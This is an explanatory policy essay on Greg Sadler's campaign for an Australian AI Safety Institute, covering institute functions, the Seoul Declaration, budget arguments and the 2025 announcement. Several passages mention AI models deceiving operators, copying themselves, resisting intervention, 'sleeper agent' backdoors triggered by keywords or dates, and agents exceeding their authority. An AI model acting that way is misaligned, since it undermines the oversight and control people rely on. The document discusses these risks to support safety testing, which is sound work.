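# Greg Sadler's case for an Australian AI Safety Institute, and the institute Australia set up

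## AI safety institutes and Greg Sadler's role in the Australian debate

Greg Sadler is an Australian policy advocate and former public servant who spent well over a year asking his government for an AI safety institute. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems, study their risks and advise ministers, usually without the power to regulate. Britain opened the first in November 2023. By August 2024, when Sadler took his case to an Australian Senate inquiry, the United States, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore had set one up or begun to.

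Sadler runs the charity Good Ancestors and speaks for Australians for AI Safety, a campaign that publishes open letters from experts and citizens. Through both he argued that Australia had committed to creating an institute at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and had not done so. He called this a broken promise, and whether he was right depends on what Australia signed. On 25 November 2025 the government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute, and a week later it made the institute part of its National AI Plan. How much Sadler won depends on what an institute of this kind can do.

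### What an AI safety institute does

The British institute is the usual model. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three tasks: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do and how well its safeguards hold. Ministers named four areas to begin with. Staff would check whether a model makes it easier to plan a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon. They would try to break the safeguards, either by attacking a whole system or by examining a single component. They would look for harm to society, such as manipulation and discrimination. They would also test for loss of control, the danger that people can no longer restrain a system, by checking whether a model can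 deceive its operators, copy itself without help, or adapt when someone tries to intervene.

Much of this work is most useful before release, while the developer can still fix faults or hold the model back. Some of it can only be done after release, because effects on society show up in usage data and incident reports.

The argument for giving the job to a government was partly about trust, because in 2023 most tests of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also need sensitive knowledge that governments have and companies mostly do not. Research was part of the job because evaluators who do not know how to draw out a model's full ability will underestimate it. Ministers conceded at the outset that evaluations might never find the limits of what a system can do or prove that its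 safeguards work.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) before release. They take this figure from the annual report of the institute's parent department, so it is the government's own count. Outsiders can more easily confirm that several other national institutes now use Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations.

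The institute is not a regulator, so it cannot set rules, demand documents or punish firms that refuse. The UK government ruled out that role in 2023, saying the institute would not certify any system as safe, would hold no responsibility for decisions to release one, and would exchange information on a voluntary basis. If its staff find that a model can help someone build a weapon, they can tell the company and ministers, but somebody else has to act. This had not changed by October 2026. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), staff of the AI Security Institute, as the body is now called, wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

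The lack of legal power matters most when the institute wants access to a model before its release. An unreleased model normally runs only on computers its developer controls, so outsiders can test it only if the developer agrees. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute relies on the companies' goodwill, and that only new legislation could change this.

Goodwill did not guarantee British testers access to new American models in September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, launched new models on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both firms to keep the models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that Washington had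 the same policy for every new frontier model. Neither firm had confirmed the arrangement when Kelly wrote. Washington then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Although short, it affected the longest-established institute and came at the request of a close ally, so a newer institute in a smaller country could hardly expect better treatment.

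An institute can partly get round this problem by testing open-weight models. Their developers publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with enough computing power can test them without asking permission. The AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found their hacking ability similar to that of closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute without AI companies' cooperation could therefore still study models close to the frontier, at least in hacking, but it could not warn anyone about a closed model before its release.

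### The other institutes and their changing names

Other countries set up similar bodies, often with British help. In early 2025, Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute, which is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In an article from that year, which Open Forum reposted as *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, Sadler wrote that the institute's priorities were much the same. He thought "security" was perhaps the better word from the start, since the dangers were matters of national security, and that Australia might use it too.

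The American institute began under President Biden as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus more towards the commercial potential of AI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that safety testing remained part of its job. The center works through voluntary agreements with developers. It concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

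The centre has used that last name since the autumn of 2026, after President Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* explains the change as a tribute to the technology's promise. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes a centre with $10 million a year, no permanent leader and no recent published research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now answered informally to a White House office.

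Japan set up its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. Much of its work has been written guidance, including guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming them, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Canada, South Korea and Singapore also have institutes, and the Canadian and Singaporean ones still have "safety" in their names.

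These bodies share methods and results through a network that governments established in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia belonged from the beginning, a year before it announced an institute, so membership did not require one.

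The network's output so far is technical. Around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, it completed its first guidance document, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, draw out a model's abilities and make their results comparable with those of others. Members do not all want the same thing from the network. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the American centre would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

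When Australia announced its AI Safety Institute, Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of theirs. The network dropped the word within weeks of the announcement.

### What Australia agreed to in Seoul

Britain hosted the first government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the Seoul summit that followed, ten countries, including Australia, and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024.

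In the fourth paragraph of the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders support participants' "existing and ongoing efforts" to "create or expand AI safety institutes", research programmes, supervisory bodies or other relevant institutions. The same sentence also covers cooperation on research and links between these organisations.

The sentence does not oblige a country to create an institute. Its verb is "support", it sets no deadline, and a government could claim that a research programme or a supervisory body meets its terms. Read strictly, it does not even apply to a country that has no effort under way.

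The other Seoul texts are no firmer. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts. In the annex, the leaders "commend the collective work" of building such institutions and express a "shared ambition" to form an international network. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate statement planning to share good practice and test data "through our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", which again leaves open whether a country uses a safety institute or another body.

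Sadler's side treated the Seoul Declaration as a promise. *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, an August 2024 press release from Australians for AI Safety, said the participants, including Australia, had committed to "create or expand" AI safety institutes. The quoted words are accurate, but the release omits the two phrases that make the sentence weak, "support existing and ongoing efforts" before them and "research programmes and/or other relevant institutions" after them. The release also dates the declaration to 24 May, the day the Australian department posted its copy. In 2025, Sadler again wrote of Australia's "commitment under the Seoul Declaration" to create an institute, and called Australia the only signatory that had not yet met its commitments.

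The claim that Australia broke a commitment overstates what it signed, because the text contains no commitment to create an institute. The complaint still has some basis. The paragraph is worded as if participants are building such institutions, and the annex anticipates a network of them. Australia endorsed both and then went eighteen months without announcing an institute. A critic could fairly call that slow, or out of keeping with the spirit of the summit.

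### Sadler, Good Ancestors and Australians for AI Safety

Sadler came to AI policy after 15 years in the Australian public service. His biography in the Open Forum article lists work on disaster planning and preparation, and on assessing the risks of foreign interference (covert attempts by other states to influence Australian affairs). Good Ancestors, in a funding appeal on the charity fundraising site Manifund, adds work on the response to COVID-19, the security of computer networks and critical infrastructure, and counter-terrorism (including chemical, biological and nuclear threats), as well as a period as a senior political adviser. This background helps explain why he tends to treat advanced AI as a hazard that a state should prepare for, as it does for a pandemic or an attack on the power grid, and why he writes about dependence on foreign expertise as a security official might.

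Sadler leads the charity Good Ancestors, also called Good Ancestors Policy, which works on global catastrophic risks. It counts pandemics and large disasters among these risks, as well as AI, and estimated that about 80% of its effort went to AI safety. Besides Sadler, it names three staff: Nathan Sherburn; Luke Freeman, who used to run the donors' organisation Giving What We Can; and Emily Grundy, a former AI governance researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sadler is also on the boards or advisory boards of several other charities, including Effective Altruism Australia. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and it has long been a source of both for AI safety.

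The charity describes its method as an "inside game" of briefing ministers, advisers and departments, and an "outside game" of working with the press and allies so that officials hear similar ideas from several directions. Its allies have included churches, unions and youth groups. It reported a roughly tenfold increase in meetings with elected officials over the preceding year. It also said that the government had used its briefs in internal decisions, but that it could not make all of its evidence public. These claims come from an appeal for donations, so they are more reliable on the charity's methods than on its influence.

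The charity's money comes from grants and donations, including a grant from the 2025 round of ACX Grants, a programme attached to the American blog Astral Codex Ten. The charity says it does not want more than half of its funding to come from any single donor. It also says money for this kind of work is hard to find in Australia, because of charity law and because most large international funders concentrate on the United States.

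The British institute has also funded Good Ancestors' work on novel AI risks. This is relevant to Sadler's case because he was urging Australia to build a counterpart to a body that had supported his charity. Good Ancestors disclosed the funding itself and describes it as support for research, not for the campaign.

Australians for AI Safety is the more public of the two organisations. Good Ancestors helps organise it, and Sadler is its spokesperson and the contact on its press releases, so the two groups are hard to separate in practice. The campaign adds support from other people, including more than 40 Australian AI experts who joined it in asking for an AI safety institute in a 2024 submission to the Senate inquiry.

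## The first proposals: the 2024 Senate inquiry and the January 2025 budget submission

### What campaigners asked for in 2023

Campaigners began calling for action on AI safety in 2023, but they did not ask for an institute in their first open letter. On the day the government announced the institute, Sadler's campaign, Australians for AI Safety, described the decision as a response to calls "dating back to 2023" (*AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement*, 2025).

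They sent that letter in July 2023 to Ed Husic, the industry minister, who was consulting the public on how to regulate AI. According to *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), a forum post from the time, the letter asked him to recognise that AI might cause a catastrophe or even human extinction, deal with that risk alongside better-known ones, work with other countries on governance, and support safety research. The accompanying press release, Australians for AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, came closer to proposing an institute. It mentioned a new Singaporean foundation that develops AI tests and a European centre that examines algorithms, and noted that Australia was "yet to propose a national lab of this kind".

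Good Ancestors' *Safe and Responsible AI* outlines its own submission to Husic, which called for an Australian lab to "assess and build safe AI models" and for more AI expertise in government. In October 2023, Good Ancestors Policy's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023) urged the state to help create a "national laboratory for AI safety", which the state would use to check and monitor the AI systems in use there. Britain opened its institute a few weeks later. The idea of a national testing body therefore goes back to 2023, though the name and the narrower focus on frontier models came afterwards.

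The charity also ran workshops to help the wider community respond to Husic's consultation. About 50 people had attended by the time of the forum post, and roughly 70% of them said they would have been unlikely to make a submission without the workshops.

### The Senate inquiry

In March 2024 the Senate set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence to examine the opportunities and harms of AI in Australia. Good Ancestors' submission proposed an institute with three functions, listed in its *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*: evaluating advanced AI systems, driving research on the safety of frontier AI, and working with its foreign counterparts. These functions are close to the British institute's remit. The list no longer included building models, which had been part of the 2023 proposal. At least one other submission asked for an institute. Hunter Jay, a software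 engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, recommended one early in 2024, according to Jay's *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*.

Sadler gave evidence on 16 August 2024. He praised Australia's existing National AI Centre but said that its focus on adoption gave it a "competing requirement with safety". He wanted a separate institute "on the UK model" that would concentrate on the dangers of next-generation models. Senator David Pocock, an independent on the committee, later quoted the passage in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024).

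The government's account of the National AI Centre supports Sadler's description. In its reply to the committee, the Australian Government (2026) called the centre its leading body for "supporting industry to unlock the economic benefits of AI". The centre also promotes responsible use, for example with template policies for companies and a guide to labelling AI-generated content. But this work helps businesses that use AI products, and it would not reveal whether a new model could help someone make a weapon.

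It is less clear that the job required a separate organisation. A body that ministers judge by how many firms take up AI has a motive to play down bad news, so there is good reason to keep the testers apart from it. But the British model separates them only partly, because the British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the AI industry. The department's *Assuring a responsible future for AI* sets out its plan to expand the market in AI testing.

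Two companies backed the proposal at the hearings. Lee Hickin, who led AI policy for Microsoft in Asia, said Australian business would benefit from the country joining the emerging network of institutes. Soroush Pour, chief executive of the start-up Harmony Intelligence, warned of grave risks to public safety and predicted that an institute would help create "a powerful new export industry". Harmony tests AI models for developers and governments, so it stood to gain from such an industry. The proposal posed little risk to Microsoft because the institute would have no power to regulate it.

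Australians for AI Safety reported that after hearing what Canada and Britain spent on their institutes, Pocock said, "That seems very doable to me". He was also concerned that Husic had appointed temporary expert groups but done nothing to create a permanent institute. In his additional comments, published with the committee's report in November 2024, he recommended that the government fund "a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget".

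That recommendation came from one senator. None of the committee's own 13 recommendations in the Australian Senate's *Final report* (2024) was for a safety institute. The committee's first priority was a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, and it wanted the list of high-risk uses to include general-purpose models. The two members from the opposition Coalition, McGrath and Reynolds, thought such a law should be a last resort. Their *Dissenting report from Senator the Hon James McGrath and Senator the Hon* warned of red tape and lost productivity. They did not propose an institute without regulatory powers, which might have met that objection.

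The government took until April 2026 to reply to the committee. By then it had announced an institute, which it cited in response to Pocock's recommendation.

### The case put to Treasury

In January 2025, Good Ancestors took the proposal to Treasury, asking for A$8–50 million a year. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* summarises five reasons for the proposal, with the economic ones first.

The charity estimated that AI could be worth between A$45 billion and A$600 billion a year to Australia by 2030. It also pointed to a growing world market for AI assurance, the business of testing, auditing and certifying AI systems. It thought Australia could do well in that market because of its record in mining safety, aviation standards and food biosecurity. The charity reported that 69% of Australians were worried about AI safety, the highest share in the world, and said a lack of trust was the main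 thing holding back adoption.

The charity turned to the dangers only after that, arguing that the government could not oversee fast-improving systems without its own technical staff. Its last reason was that Australia had already made relevant commitments. One was the Seoul Declaration, which does not oblige anyone to create an institute. The charity also cited the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI summit and the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI, and said both required the technical ability to evaluate risks.

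The domestic example came from the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The commission had recommended a body to monitor automated decisions in government services, and the Senate committee endorsed this too. Robodebt is good evidence that officials need to understand the systems they run, but a body that audits welfare decisions would do very different work from one that tests frontier models.

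### The cost compared with the benefit

Good Ancestors wrote that its proposed budget was "just 0.001–0.1%" of the potential yearly benefits from accelerated AI adoption by 2030. The low figure correctly rounds 0.0013%, which is the smallest budget (A$8 million) as a share of the largest benefit (A$600 billion). The high figure correctly rounds 0.11%, which is the largest budget (A$50 million) as a share of the smallest benefit (A$45 billion).

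These comparisons divide the cost by A$45–600 billion, the charity's range for the value of AI adoption as a whole, but Australia would get much of that value even without an institute. A fair comparison would set the cost against the extra benefit an institute brings, which nobody had estimated.

The Tech Council of Australia, which represents technology companies, had modelled fast and slow adoption, and in its submission Good Ancestors put the difference in annual value by 2030 at 156%. If slow adoption is worth A$45 billion a year, the bottom of Good Ancestors' range, then fast adoption is worth about A$115 billion, or about A$70 billion a year more. Microsoft gave the Senate inquiry the same A$115 billion as an upper forecast, according to Cyber Daily, so A$45 billion and A$115 billion are probably the two ends of the Tech Council's range.

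This allows a better argument than the one Good Ancestors made. An institute costing A$50 million a year would pay for itself if it closed about 0.07% of that A$70 billion gap. At A$8 million a year, it would need to close about 0.01%. Sadler's side therefore needs to show only that an institute would increase adoption very slightly, not that it would transform public opinion.

However, almost any policy could meet such a low threshold. Training for small firms or a new AI law might meet it, so the calculation gives Treasury no reason to choose an institute over either. It also assumes that an institute would speed up adoption at all.

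### Would an institute make people trust AI?

That would happen only if safety fears are keeping people from using AI and an institute would relieve those fears. Sadler told the press in August 2024 that the government would miss its economic goals for AI "unless it can satisfy Australians that it's working to make AI safe". Terry Flew, a University of Sydney professor who signed a later letter from the campaign, likewise said in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* that people who do not trust AI will be reluctant to use it.

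There is good evidence that Australians are worried about AI. The campaign cited a Lowy Institute poll in which more than half thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and University of Queensland research in which 80% called AI risk a global priority. Most respondents in the Queensland research also wanted the government to focus on preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes". This concern is a fair democratic argument for an institute, whether or not AI adoption increases.

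The evidence that worry holds back use is weaker. In its 2026 reply, the government reported that 40% of small and medium-sized businesses had adopted AI and that Australia ranked highly in consumer use. A country can evidently use AI widely while worrying about it. Use might still be higher if people worried less, particularly in hospitals or banks, where mistakes can do serious harm, but polls about general attitudes cannot show whether it would be.

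An institute's effect on trust is the least certain part of the case. In an open letter of March 2025, experts compared AI with aviation (Kalkine Media, *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*) and argued that Australians hesitate to use AI because the country has not built the frameworks that would give them confidence. But passengers' trust in aviation owes a lot to regulators who can ground an unsafe aircraft, and an institute could not withdraw an unsafe model. The comparison better supports the AI Act that the experts also requested. An honest institute would also sometimes publish alarming results. These would serve the public but could slow adoption, and Treasury would then not get the faster growth it had paid for.

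### The US$276 billion market

In August 2024 the campaign wrote that the assurance industry "could be worth" US$276 billion by the end of the decade. In January 2025 Good Ancestors told Treasury that the market "will reach" that figure.

The number comes from Juniper Ventures, and Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) used it in *Assuring growth* to urge the British government to support the industry. Juniper's model has the market growing from US$1.6 billion in 2023 to US$276 billion in 2030, more than doubling each year on average. The definition of the market is very broad. It covers security hardware, content moderation and techniques for aligning AI with its developers' goals, and it includes technologies that "do not yet exist or are still in their infancy".

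Juniper is an investment firm in San Francisco that backs only AI assurance start-ups, according to DNV, a company that has invested US$2.5 million in Juniper's second fund. Juniper may know the field well, but it also raises money from people who believe the field will grow.

Other forecasts are far lower, though they cover narrower markets. Gartner (2026) expects spending on securing AI to reach almost US$7.7 billion in 2028. A market report publicised in GlobeNewswire's *AI Trust Risk and Security Management Trends Analysis and Growth Forecasts* (2025) forecasts that this category will reach US$7.44 billion in 2030, about 2.7% of Juniper's total.

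Estimates for Britain allow a closer comparison. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways calculated that British firms could earn about £18 billion a year by 2030 if they won the same share of Juniper's market as they had of cybersecurity. Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth* reports that the British government expects its assurance market to be worth £6.5 billion by 2035. That is little more than a third of the first estimate, for a date five years later. The estimates may differ partly because they count different services, since assurance providers told the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, that nobody agrees on which services count as assurance.

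Even a very large market would not show that an institute could win Australia a share of it. Britain had the world's largest institute when Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wrote, yet they thought British assurance firms faced weak demand and uncertainty about future rules. They proposed £10 million in seed grants from the institute's budget and £50 million for prizes and similar incentives. They also proposed a three-year path to mandatory safety standards, because firms that must comply with a standard will pay for help. By that reasoning, an Australian institute would do more for the industry if it came with grants and binding rules, but Good Ancestors had costed only the institute.

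### The need for in-house expertise

The fourth reason Good Ancestors listed, the government's need for technical staff, is a better argument for Sadler's proposal. The UK government had made the same case in 2023, when it wrote that responsible action on AI required governments to "develop their own sophisticated technical and sociotechnical expertise".

Suppose a company releases a model and assures ministers that it cannot help anyone attack a power station. Ministers may have to decide within days whether to warn the operators, and later whether to change the law. If nobody in government can test the model or judge tests run by others, ministers have to take the company's word. Foreign institutes can share their results, and contractors such as Harmony can run tests for a fee, but someone in government still has to know which tests to ask for and whether to believe the results. This argument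 would hold even if an institute had no effect on public trust or on the growth of an export industry. The government eventually gave its institute a similar purpose, which is to help ministers, agencies and regulators keep the law up to date with AI.

Sadler wanted to keep the experts separate from the people promoting AI adoption. The budget submission made that separation harder to defend, because it presented the institute to Treasury partly as a way to speed up adoption. Ministers who funded it on that basis could reasonably judge it by how quickly businesses took up AI, and its staff would then face the same conflict that Sadler had described at the National AI Centre.

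## From the 2025 open letter to the announcement, and Sadler's reaction

### The open letter of March 2025

By March 2025 the government had still not announced an institute, and a federal election was weeks away. On 24 March, Australians for AI Safety published an open letter demanding that the next government create an AI safety institute and pass an Australian AI Act.

The second demand built on work begun by Ed Husic, who was still industry minister. In 2024 the government had consulted on "mandatory guardrails", meaning legal duties for high-risk AI, but it had not introduced a bill. The two demands were complementary, since an institute could not make a company fix a dangerous model, and officials enforcing an Act would need someone to tell them what to look for. Soroush Pour of Harmony Intelligence, who had backed an institute at the Senate hearings, asked for both when he signed the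 letter.

In *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the organisers told supporters they had picked "relatively narrow, tractable interventions" that an Australian government might realistically adopt. They also cited forecasts of a roughly 40% chance that neither major party would win a majority, a result in which small parties and independents could have bargained for the two measures. To get candidates on the record, they published a scorecard of positions in each electorate, and later reported that tens of thousands of Australians had used it. Labor won a clear majority in the lower house, so the bargaining never took place.

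In its press release on the letter, the campaign also appealed to Australia's own AI Ethics Principles, which call for transparency and reliability. It said that frontier systems are opaque and hard to predict, and that an institute could lead the technical work of changing that. Sadler focused on the broken Seoul commitment, saying it "sets a dangerous precedent" for Australia to commit formally to something and then not do it.

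Anyone could sign the letter. By May the campaign was describing the signatories as hundreds of experts, public figures and concerned citizens, without saying how many were experts. The best known was Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford who writes about risks to humanity's survival. He warned that Australia might have "little say on the AI systems that will increasingly affect its future".

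### The security argument

Two weeks later, on 8 April, Sadler made a fuller case in *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025), published in The Strategist, the commentary site of a defence think tank, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. His charity's budget submission had led with the economic case, but this article, written for The Strategist's readers, reduced it to a passing mention of the assurance industry.

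He began with the commitments Australia made in Seoul, arguing that it was a bad time to break promises to partners such as Britain, South Korea and the European Union because global norms were eroding. He then pointed out that China had created an AI safety institute and signalled that it wanted to work with the Western ones. He did not explain why this mattered, but presumably he meant that Australia now lagged behind a rival as well as its allies.

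He described the United States as "radically deregulating its tech sector", taking risks by building AI into government, and racing China to artificial general intelligence, a theoretical system that would rival human thinking. He concluded that the companies building frontier models were now less likely to deal with the dangers at source. He listed these dangers as cyberattacks, the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over advanced systems. He thought AI might transform society during the next term of government, though he acknowledged that experts disagreed about the timing.

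If Sadler was right about the United States, Australia had good reason to act, but it is less obvious that an institute was the right response. A company under little pressure at home to fix a dangerous model would feel only slightly more from a critical Australian report. A legal condition on selling the model in Australia would add more pressure. An institute could still warn Australian agencies in time for them to prepare, even if the developer did nothing.

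Sadler also saw merit in an AI Act, but he expected an institute to be easier for political reasons. In March the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and X, had urged President Trump to bring Australia's News Media Bargaining Code into a trade war. The code is meant to make large platforms pay news publishers. In the same submission, the association complained about Australia's proposed rules for high-risk AI. An Act might therefore hurt Australia in trade talks. An institute would place no duties on American companies, and Sadler called it "an immediate way to protect Australian interests" without those political risks.

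This was a shrewd reading of the politics, but it had a drawback for someone who wanted both an institute and an Act. The institute was easy to accept because it would not force companies to do anything, so a government reluctant to pass an Act could offer the institute instead.

He also argued that relying on other countries for technical knowledge of AI would weaken Australia's bargaining position. In other areas of security, he wrote, "we've seen dependency used as a bargaining chip", though he gave no example. The White House's request in September 2026 to keep new American models from British testers comes close to being one. It supports his concern about dependency more than his case for an institute, since Britain had an institute and the request was made anyway.

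Sadler ended the article by suggesting that "security" might be a better word than "safety" for the institute's name. The word suited the rest of his argument, but the government did not adopt it.

### Was Australia the only signatory without an institute?

Sadler's side repeated this claim throughout 2025. The Seoul Declaration did not oblige anyone to create an institute, but the claim could still be true if read only as a statement of who had one.

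The text reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists eleven signatories: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of these clearly had a suitable body by 2025. The EU had its AI Office, which Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* dates to 29 May 2024, eight days after the declaration. The paper lists regulation first among the office's functions, so the office is a different kind of body from the British institute.

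The claim is hard to confirm for Germany and Italy, which both signed the declaration in their own right but belong to the international network only through the EU. Sadler and his charity, Good Ancestors, named no German or Italian institute. When Good Ancestors repeated the claim in August 2025, it cited only the declaration, which lists the signatories but doesn't cover what they set up afterwards.

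One could count the EU's AI Office for both countries. But then a signatory can meet the Seoul terms through a regulator it shares with its neighbours, and Australia could have looked for an equally flexible way to comply. So Australia was probably not the only signatory in default if the terms require a national institute, and it may not have been in default at all if they allow other arrangements.

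In August, Good Ancestors also made a narrower claim, that Australia and Kenya were the only members of the international network of AI safety institutes that didn't have one. This claim avoids the problem of Germany and Italy and is nearly as embarrassing for Australia.

Ministers eventually conceded that Australia had committed in Seoul to setting up an institute. When they announced it, Assistant Minister Andrew Charlton told reporters that Australia had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute" at the summit, and Industry Minister Tim Ayres called it "a commitment that Australia signed up to" (Australian Government, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). The government had been vaguer just after the summit, when it welcomed the declaration's "focus on cooperation and advancing AI safety research". The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a university research centre in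 Sydney, described the 2024 commitment as a commitment to join the network.

Ministers' statements in 2025 cannot add an obligation to a 2024 text, and ministers had an obvious interest in presenting a new policy as a promise kept. But the government can hardly complain that campaigners held it to a commitment when its own ministers described it as one.

### The appeal to new ministers

Husic lost his post after the May election. The campaign sent the open letter to Ayres and Charlton on 14 May, which it described as Ayres's first day in the job. It asked them to move faster on the two matters where it said Husic had been slow. It also said that Husic had personally promised in Seoul to set up an institute, a stronger claim than it had made before.

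In the press release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy, Sadler told the new ministers that their decisions over the next 12 months would be "pivotal" and would determine whether Australia "shapes its AI future or is controlled by it".

Good Ancestors published a white paper to go with the appeal. In *Australian AI Policy White Paper*, its online summary, the charity recommended an institute that would build expertise, assess risks, develop tools and "aid regional partners". The last of these was a new job, absent from the three functions it had given the Senate. The charity also wanted ministers to:

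- pass an AI Act
- recruit Australian AI experts working overseas to the government's expert panel
- add guidance on advanced systems to the voluntary AI Safety Standard
- bid to host an international AI summit
- invest in computing power that runs on clean energy.

For the longer term, the white paper proposed a global treaty that could cap how capable AI systems become, which is far more ambitious than anything in the open letter. The charity did not hide this proposal, but a minister who agreed to an institute was agreeing to the smallest part of the charity's long programme.

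In August the charity added evidence from a survey of 64 experts in AI, law, public policy and security, who judged how well existing government measures would handle five threats from AI. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reported that over 93% found the measures inadequate against loss of control, 86% against misuse of open-weight models, and 80% against AI agents that exceed their authority.

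The experts also rated how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years. Their median answer for both open-weight misuse and unreliable agents was "likely or probable". But A$20 million in economic damage was enough to count as moderate, and one serious data breach could cost that much, so the ratings are weaker evidence that the experts expected the catastrophes Sadler wanted an institute to study. The median expert did think, though, that loss of control, if it happened, would kill more than 1,000 people or do comparable damage.

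Good Ancestors used the survey in *Horizon 2* (2025), its 29 August submission on the next phase of Australia's cyber security strategy. Its first recommendation was to set up an institute as "a technical, not regulatory, body" on the British model. The charity wanted the institute to sit within the government's cyber security structure and coordinate with the Australian Cyber Security Centre. One problem the institute might work on was the "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well in tests but becomes harmful when a hidden trigger appears, such as a date or a keyword.

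The second recommendation described the AI Act in more detail than the open letter had. Leading developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and an assessment of each model. A regulator or minister could require companies to follow recognised international standards, and adopt new standards as they appeared. Open-weight models would need tougher safeguards than closed ones, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model.

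### The announcement of 25 November

By then, the government was divided over the Act. Husic, now on the backbench, still publicly supported it. The institute was less divisive, and the two ministers announced it on 25 November 2025.

Ayres and Charlton wrote in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that the institute would evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and help the government respond to risks. It would carry out technical assessments, publish research, work with institutes abroad and advise on where the law needed updating. They also wrote that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounded like an enforcement role. A week later, the National AI Plan made clear that the institute would advise existing regulators, who would enforce the law.

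Ayres said the institute would operate from his own department, Industry, Science and Resources, and start early in 2026. He would not give a budget before the mid-year economic update but promised that it would be "funded to do its job properly". The budget turned out to be A$29.9 million. The institute would share a minister with the National AI Centre, which promotes AI, although Sadler had wanted that promotion kept separate from safety work. In August, Good Ancestors had proposed a cyber security setting for the institute instead.

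The ministers gave several reasons besides the Seoul commitment. Ayres wanted to protect Australians from "malign uses" of AI and make them confident enough to use it. Charlton said AI was changing so fast that any rules would be out of date within six or twelve months of being written, whereas an institute could keep learning. That is a fair objection to writing detailed technical rules into a statute, but a weaker one to the Act that Good Ancestors had described, which would have let a regulator adopt new standards without going back to parliament.

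### How Sadler and others reacted

Sadler was delighted, and said in the release from Australians for AI Safety, "Everyone I've spoken to this morning is incredibly excited by this announcement." He described an institute as "one of the key measures experts have been calling for" and said a world-leading one would "put us on the path to global leadership". He thanked the government for "taking concrete and credible action to keep Australians safe", and credited the experts and citizens who had signed letters, made submissions and contacted their MPs.

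The campaign called its mood "cautiously optimistic", though other people voiced the caution in the release. Michael Noetel, an associate professor at the University of Queensland, was most concerned about leadership. Noetel wanted a director who was focused on frontier AI and had "credibility in Silicon Valley", because the institute would have to attract scarce staff and negotiate with companies for access to their models. Alexander Saeri, an AI governance researcher at the same university, thought the institute needed enough funding for talent and computing power, and should concentrate on risks "likely to cause severe or even catastrophic harm", leaving AI's other problems to other bodies.

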